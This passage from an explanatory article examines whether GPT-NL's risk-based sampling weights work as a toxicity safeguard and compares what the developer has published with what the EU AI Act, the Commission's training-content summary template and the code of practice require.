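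None of this evidence isolates the effect of the sampling weights, because there is only one GPT-NL mixture to test. The closest result is that, when annealing began, the model got worse at predicting low- and medium-quality text and kept improving on high-quality text. This supports the plan to leave lower-quality text out of annealing. It also suggests that a late change in the mixture affected what the model predicts well, although the learning rate changed at the same time. Predicting scanned archives less accurately doesn't mean that the model writes fewer insults.

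### What to disclose, and what EU law requires

An outsider needs four things to check the safeguard:

- **The rating criteria**, including the harmful-text rate or other evidence that separates one risk level from the next.
- **The risk level of each source**, rated before the developer sees any results.
- **The upsampling factor of each source in each phase**, counted from the files that the model actually read, since planned factors can differ from what happened.
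- **The comparison run**, with its prompts, scorer, number of outputs and number of training runs, including any results that showed no improvement.

TNO promises on its project page to document its choices and how it addresses risks such as bias. It also says it will share the model's weights under a controlled licence. Researchers could then measure the model's toxicity, but they could not tell how much the sampling weights contributed without a comparison model trained with different ones.

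The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at roughly 10²³ calculations in training. GPT-NL took nearly three times that many to train, so it probably qualifies.

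Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that a developer must keep. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned them, and any "measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources" or identifiable biases. The developer must also document the main design choices and the reasons for them. A developer who relies on risk-based weights could reasonably be expected to describe them there. Developers must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but need not publish it. Models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from this duty, though GPT-NL probably doesn't qualify because its licence is controlled.

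Developers publish a summary of the training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. They name the large public datasets, describe other sources more generally, list the most heavily used websites and explain how they removed illegal content. The template does not require sampling weights, and it requires the amount of training text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-NL's developer would report the same band whether the model was trained on its archives once or twenty times.

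The code of practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter puts the Annex XI requirements into a standard form. Its safety chapter includes commitments to model evaluations and adversarial testing, but applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and GPT-NL is far below that level.

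| Disclosure | Published for GPT-NL | Required by EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Rating criteria | General concerns, no thresholds | In general terms, to authorities on request |
| Risk level of each source | Promised, but absent from the metadata guide | Not specifically |
| Upsampling factors | By language, quality and arrival date | Not specifically |
| Comparison run | None known | No |

A developer could therefore meet all these duties without giving anyone a way to check the safeguard. Publishing the risk levels and upsampling factors would add one short table to the public summary and would not reveal any licensed text.
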